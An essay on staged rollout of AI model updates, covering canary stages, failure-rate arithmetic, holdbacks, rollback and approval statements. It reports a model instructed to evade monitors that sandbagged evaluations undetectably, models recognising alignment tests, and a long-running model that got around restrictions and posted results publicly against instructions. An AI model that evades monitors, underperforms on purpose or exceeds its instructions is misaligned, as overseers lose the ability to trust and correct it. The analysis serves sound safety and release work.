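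The agreement might mean that a model's everyday behaviour predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high, or that common faults, such as made-up facts, largely determine Petri's overall score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they had to infer some of the model names on the Petri chart from release dates. Until someone finds out which is right, a team should look at the most serious individual conversations as well as the score.

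### When the model recognises the test

Artificial situations are often easy for a model to recognise. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that this awareness influenced the model's decisions more in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. A failure in such a test is therefore more informative than a clean result.

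Some audits look for behaviour that a model conceals or shows only under certain conditions. One way to test such an audit is to give a model something to hide. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. The experiment still shows that an audit based on the model's written reasoning could miss any hidden behaviour. OpenAI concludes that developers need audits that go beyond the chain of thought. This overview gives no detection rate, so a release team cannot use the result to calculate how much confidence to place in a clean audit.

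### Why finding a failure doesn't give its frequency

If a red team makes a model fail on 30 of 500 prompts, the 6% failure rate describes those prompts. It doesn't mean that the model will fail on 6% of users' requests, or on any other particular share of them. For a failure with a known trigger,

failure rate in use = share of requests with the trigger × probability of failure given the trigger.

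A directed search can measure how often a model fails under a particular condition, but how often that condition occurs has to come from records of real use. Suppose a particular combination of tools makes an agent fail in 40% of tests, and records show that 20 of the example service's 100 million daily requests use that combination. The team should expect about eight failures a day.

Sometimes nobody can recognise the trigger in the records, or it has never occurred. If a random sample of one million requests contains no cases, up to 300 cases a day are still plausible, so the failure could happen daily or never happen outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a failure can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place.

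Even the trend in a directed test can mislead. On Challenging Prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to 0.0% with GPT-5.4, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Apparently the developer had fixed most of what those prompts tested, while users still encountered the problem in other forms. Williams and colleagues estimated the real rate for this category from the prompt results, using the relationship between the two in earlier models, and got 0.7 per 100,000, compared with a replay forecast of 12.0.

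If an agent deletes a database in a realistic test, the developer should fix that behavior before release, however rarely the trigger would occur. The trigger's frequency matters more when a fix is costly or the harm is mild.

### Matching the test to the failure

No method here covers every kind of failure, so the choice depends on what the team suspects:

| Suspected failure | Test most likely to reveal it | What the test can still miss |
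|---|---|---|
| Frequent faults, including faults in the live servers | Canary with a control group | Faults that monitoring doesn't recognise |
| Common behaviour that users like, such as flattery | Replay with a grader for that behaviour | Effects that build up over many replies |
| New misbehaviour in ordinary chats, above about 1 in 200,000 messages | Replay with an open-ended audit | Misbehaviour that depends on new products or tools |
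| Rare bad answers to ordinary queries | Repeated sampling and tail estimates | A special trigger absent from the sample |
| Failures in a rare language, configuration or set of permissions | Tests built for that context, then users recruited from it | Combinations that nobody lists |
| Failures after many turns, long tasks or a pause | Long synthetic sessions that cross the relevant threshold | Behaviour of real users that the simulation lacks |
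| Failures after weeks of use | Continued observation of the first cohort | Failures that take longer than the cohort has had the update |
| Failures on a particular date | Tests with the clock moved forward | News and requests that don't exist yet |
| Behaviour that the model conceals | Audits that go beyond its written reasoning | Forms of concealment that the auditors can't detect |
| A rare trigger that nobody has imagined | A large, varied cohort with sensitive monitoring | Any trigger that hasn't occurred by the end of the rollout |

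## Deciding whether to expand, hold or roll back

Even a team that runs every suitable test may first learn of a failure from a user. From then on, the harm depends on how many people have the update and how quickly the team can stop it.

### What a small stage saves

Cohort size doesn't affect the average number of failures that occur before monitoring detects one. If failures are independent and monitoring detects each with probability *r*, the average is 1/*r*, including the detected failure. If monitoring detects one in ten, the average is ten. A smaller cohort reduces only the number of further failures that occur while the team responds.

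Let *f* be the share of traffic on the new version, *N* the service's daily requests, *p* the failure rate and *L* the delay in days between recognising a failure and stopping the update. Then

further failures = *f* × *N* × *p* × *L*.

For a failure rate of one in ten million, 100 million requests a day and a two-day response, the averages are:

| Share of traffic | Further failures | Total if monitoring recognises all | Total if it recognises 1 in 10 |
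|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 100% | 20 | 21 | 30 |

A full release causes about 18 times as many failures as a 1% stage when monitoring is perfect, but only three times as many when monitoring is poor, because more of the harm then occurs before anyone responds.

Google uses a simpler model, in which harm is proportional to the share of traffic on the faulty version, and detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. The assumption about timing is reasonable for a version that fails 20% of its requests. But a failure that occurs once in ten million requests takes a hundred times as long to appear at 1% of traffic as at full release, so only the harm done after the failure is recognized shrinks in proportion to traffic.

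The team also has to hold the rollout as soon as it recognises a failure. In the example schedule, if the team recognises a failure at the end of the second day and keeps the share at 10% for the next two days, two more failures occur on average during that time. If therollout instead continues to 50% and then 100% while engineers investigate, the average is 15 more. Holding for a day usually has little downside, so software can do it automatically on the first credible report of serious harm, and people can then decide whether to expand or roll back.

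Two days may be optimistic, since Anthropic took over a week to trace the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. A one-week delay would raise the average number of further failures to 70 at full release, but only to 0.7 at a 1% rollout.

### Failures that a small stage can't contain

The formula assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate. But a failure triggered by a date that all users share doesn't occur until that date, and by then everyone may have the update. If 1% of requests fail on New Year's Day, about 83,000 will fail even with a two-hour response.

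A staged rollout can give some warning of a delayed failure, because the first users to receive the update are also the first to experience the failure. Suppose a failure begins 30 days after a user receives the update. In the example schedule, the first 1% of users experience it one day before the next 9%, two days before the next 40% and three days before the remaining half. A team that still monitors the first group separately and responds within two days can protect 90% of users. If the response takes a week, every group will already have had the failure. Longer gaps between stages would give more warning.

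1/*r* can't be less than one, which is a problem when a single event would be catastrophic. *f* × *N* × *p* × *L* counts only the repeats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that small or private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large public ones. Such deployments do produce fewer failures, but a hospital that loses its records during the 1% stage loses as much as it would after full release.

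LinkedIn's release method partly accounts for rare but severe failures. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) calculate a change's risk by multiplying the size of its effect by the share of users it can affect and the share of traffic that receives it. They set a minimum for both shares, so a very bad effect counts as too risky even if it reaches almost nobody.

### How much a clean stage justifies

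Developers of self-driving cars face the same decision when they enlarge a test fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a car needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. Developers cannot collect that evidence before putting cars on the road.

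They therefore make a more modest claim about the chance of an accident over a limited amount of future driving. The confidence horizon is the amount of driving for which that chance stays acceptable. Each accident-free mile extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner.

The same approach works for a model update. Suppose earlier testing makes a team 90% confident that the update adds no failures of some serious kind. If it does add them, the team has no idea of their rate, *p*. After *n* requests without a failure, the chance of at least one in the next *m* requests is

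0.1 × [(1 − *p*)^*n* − (1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*)] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)^*n*].

The cautious choice is the value of *p* that makes this chance largest. If failures are independent and monitoring recognises all of them, the results are:

| Record so far | Next step | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | One day at 1% | 10% |
| One clean day at 1% | Another day at 1% | 2.6% |
| One clean day at 1% | One day at 10% | 7.3% |
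| Clean days at 1% and 10% | One day at 50% | 5.8% |
| Clean days at 1%, 10% and 50% | One day at full release | 3.6% |
| Clean days at 1%, 10% and 50% | One year at full release | 9.9% |

A day with no observed failures at 1% is good evidence that a second day at 1% will go well, but much weaker evidence that a tenfold expansion will. It barely changes the worst case for a year of public use.

Better evidence from before the rollout would help more than a few extra clean days. If earlier testing justified 99% confidence instead of 90%, every figure in the table would fall roughly tenfold. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make an agent's worst failures much easier to forecast from a test set, with little or no loss of safety or performance. A team might also count the old version's safe record as evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when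 Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have worked out how to do this for vehicles when a change is an improvement, but a team often needs the rollout to find out whether a model update is one.

### The dispute over staged release

Defenders of staged release say that limited, monitored use finds problems that tests miss. For example, OpenAI's long-running model found ways around its restrictions only in internal use. LinkedIn's records also give some support. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments through an algorithm that recommends when to expand. It would have stopped 29% of them before they reached half of users, including 9% at the 1% stage and 13% at the 25% stage. Those percentages include large beneficial effects, so they don't show how many changes were harmful.

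Safety assessments before release can also be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, and argues that a stated risk should allow for such mistakes. Strigini (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which 90% of new airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in 100. A passenger flying on a new model then faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is among the unsafe 10%.

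After 1,000 flights without an accident, this risk estimate falls sharply, to about 0.15 in a million, because one of the bad models would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the bad models crashed only once in 100,000 flights, the same 1,000 flights would lower the risk only from 1.09 to 1.08 in a million. Likewise, a small rollout stage can show that an update doesn't fail often, but not that it is free of rare failures.

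Defenders reply that canary releases were never meant to rule out rare failures. Google's guidance supports this view, presenting canarying as a supplement to other testing and saying that no single method is a panacea.

Critics object that people treat the lack of an alarm during a stage as evidence of safety. LinkedIn's algorithm does this by default, recommending expansion if seven days of data can't settle whether a change is too risky. It also allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that exceeds the risk limit, but only a 1% chance of blocking an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues accept this imbalance because LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly.

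Expanding a rollout when the test result is inconclusive is sensible for a minor change such as a new font colour. Tests for rare model failures are usually inconclusive, so this rule would let almost every update through. For tests before the canary stage, Lonkar proposes keeping the old version when the result is inconclusive. With one-in-ten-million failures, that would block nearly every update, because few teams could run a test large enough to give a conclusive result.

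Teams should run canaries, but even experienced developers can put too much weight on a favourable trial. In the GPT-4o launch, for example, good A/B results outweighed testers' doubts. A team can guard against this by deciding in advance how much exposure each stage needs and how much remaining risk it will accept. After a stage with no observed failures, it then expands only if the upper bound on the remaining risk is low enough for the harm in question.

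### What waiting costs

LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and a typical one went through four stages of about six days each. Xu and colleagues argue that "running slower doesn't mean we are safer." For almost all of LinkedIn's measures, testing on 10% of users for one week is more likely to give a statistically significant result than testing on 5% for two weeks, because precision improves little after the first week. When they asked employees which test was more likely to do so, most chose the two-week one.

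The better rollout plan for a model update depends on the suspected failure. Suppose two plans supply the same number of requests, one over two weeks and the other over less than ten days. They are equally likely to reveal a rare random fault, but only the two-week plan can reveal a failure that needs ten days of use.

Expanding slowly can do more harm than expanding quickly and reveal less. Xu and colleagues consider a change that reduces revenue by 1%. A test on 50% of traffic can detect that loss in two days, while a test on 10% can't detect it even in two weeks. The longer test also loses more revenue, because it exposes the equivalent of 1.4 days of full traffic to the faulty version instead of one.

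Delay also leaves people with the old version's faults. Suppose the old version fails once in a million requests and the update fixes this. Keeping the update at 1% for 30 days gives a 95% chance of seeing a new failure that occurs once in ten million requests, but about 2,970 of the old failures happen in the meantime. The new fault would take nearly 300 days at full release to cause that many. If the two failures are equally bad, the team shouldn't wait. Waiting might be right if the old failure is an awkward translation and the new one is an unauthorised payment.

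Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested several update policies on 13 streams of changing data. When retraining a model carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the canary, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the overall score on 11 of the 13. These were predictive models, and every wrong prediction counted the same, so preventing one catastrophe would have barely improved a canary's score. The result applies best to updates whose errors do little harm.

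The system in that study could also keep the current model and alert a person, which is a kind of hold. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, it normally waited for the data to recover before trying to update again. In a follow-up test, updates resumed under this rule but not under a fixed waiting period. A held rollout needs a similar condition for ending the hold, or the hold may continue long after the team has solved the problem.

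Slow rollouts also create extra work. *Canary Release* advises keeping the number of versions in service to a minimum, because engineers have to manage all of them and any database change has to work with each. Google recommends small, frequent releases, which are easier to roll back and bring fixes to users sooner. If a team waits a month between releases, each one will probably contain more changes, making the cause of a new failure harder to find.

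Several changes in quick succession can make it hard to tell which one caused a problem. On 16 April 2026, after resolving two earlier problems with Claude Code, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced coding quality, and the company removed it four days later. The three problems affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Google advises running only one canary at a time to avoid such confusion.

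### After everyone has the update

A team is most likely to see a very rare failure at full release. For a failure rate of one in 100 million, the example service needs 300 days at 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing a case, but only three days at full release. The team should therefore keep monitoring closely after the last expansion and keep the old version ready to run.

A holdback gives this monitoring a control group. Xu and colleagues describe keeping about 5% of users on the old version, usually for more than a month, to learn whether an effect lasts. They found that teams learn nothing from most long holdbacks, so they recommend one only when the team has a clear question. For a language model, that question could be whether people come to rely on it more after several weeks.

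Holdbacks can also reveal a small decline that pre-release tests missed. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. If the share of acceptable answers fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power would take about 4,100 graded answers from each version. A 5% holdback at the example service would produce that many in under two minutes.

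People in the holdback miss the update's improvements. If the update fixes the one-in-a-million fault, the group will still have about five of those failures a day. A team should end the holdback early for an urgent security fix. Like any mix of versions, a holdback can also protect its members from a fault that exists only in the update, but the other 95% of users would still be exposed.

### Rehearsing rollback and limiting permanent harm

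Rollback is quickest when the old version is still running. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system for running filters that block attacks on language models. The system runs several versions side by side, and nobody can alter a version after deployment. A central program routes each customer's requests to one version, so engineers can return a customer to the old filter immediately.

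Agents are harder to roll back because they change things as they work. If the new version has stored memories in a new format, the old one may be unable to read them. Lonkar recommends that teams test the whole recovery in advance and keep whatever it requires, including:

- the old configuration and the versions of its tools
- the routing settings
- a snapshot of memory, or a way to convert it back
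- the steps for correcting changes in outside systems

Even a perfect rollback can't undo some harm. OpenAI told a long-running model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model also published them on the coding site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. That leak did little damage, but the same problem would apply if a model sent a customer's medical records to strangers. A backup may restore deleted data, whereas a company can't take back information that someone has already read, even if it sends a correction.

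The team therefore has to limit such actions before the canary starts. Lonkar suggests restricting which tools the agent can use, how many times it can call them, which data it can reach and how long it can run. Splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarises documents. An agent that edits records might instead run in shadow mode, proposing actions without carrying them out, or need a person's approval for each change.

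*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that tighter permissions will make harm less likely, less severe and less persistent. It rules out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

Restricting an agent during the canary leaves a gap in the evidence. For example, if a person approves every deletion, the team can't tell from the results what the agent would do without approval. If the team later removes the approval step, it should treat that change as a new release and restart its exposure count from zero.

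### Writing the approval statement

An approval needs to state what decision it supports. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme. They found that its main claim was not specific enough and that it was unclear which decisions the argument was meant to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests limiting claims to a particular kind of data, user group or task, because nobody can list every hazard before an AI system is in use.

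A company should also set the acceptable risk before it sees the rollout's results. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes the same order for a public authority, which would first set an acceptable failure probability and define the inputs it covers. A statistical test would then give an upper bound on the real failure rate.

Here is a model statement for an agent that works with customers' databases:

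> The release team approves version B for 10% of organisations, on condition that a person confirms every deletion. During 14 days at 1%, version B ran 60,000 sessions in which it could delete customer data without confirmation. These sessions came from 400 organisations, all working in English. The team monitored every session to its end and found no unauthorised deletions. In a separate trial, monitoring caught 45 of 50 deletions that the team staged in test accounts. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below one in 18,000 sessions of this kind, assuming that sessions are independent and that monitoring catches 90% of real deletions. The team has no evidence about other languages or sessions longer than six hours. One credible report of an unauthorised deletion will halt the expansion, and the engineer on duty has the authority to roll back.

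The bound is 3/(*nr*), where *n* is the number of sessions (60,000) and *r* is the sensitivity (0.9). The staged trial is also consistent with a sensitivity of about 0.8, which would raise the bound from one in 18,000 to one in 16,000.

"No issues found" would be equally true of this rollout and of a one-hour trial with 20 sessions, and it would leave out the reason for the approval's main condition. At 10%, the next two weeks would include about 600,000 such sessions. If the failure rate were at the upper bound of one in 18,000, that would mean about 33 unauthorised deletions. The team would have to stay at 1% for more than two years to lower that bound to one in a million.

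Even if 400 organisations have used the agent without losing data, up to 0.75% of customers could still have a configuration that makes it delete data. If 40,000 customers give the agent this access, that is up to 300 of them, which is another reason for caution.
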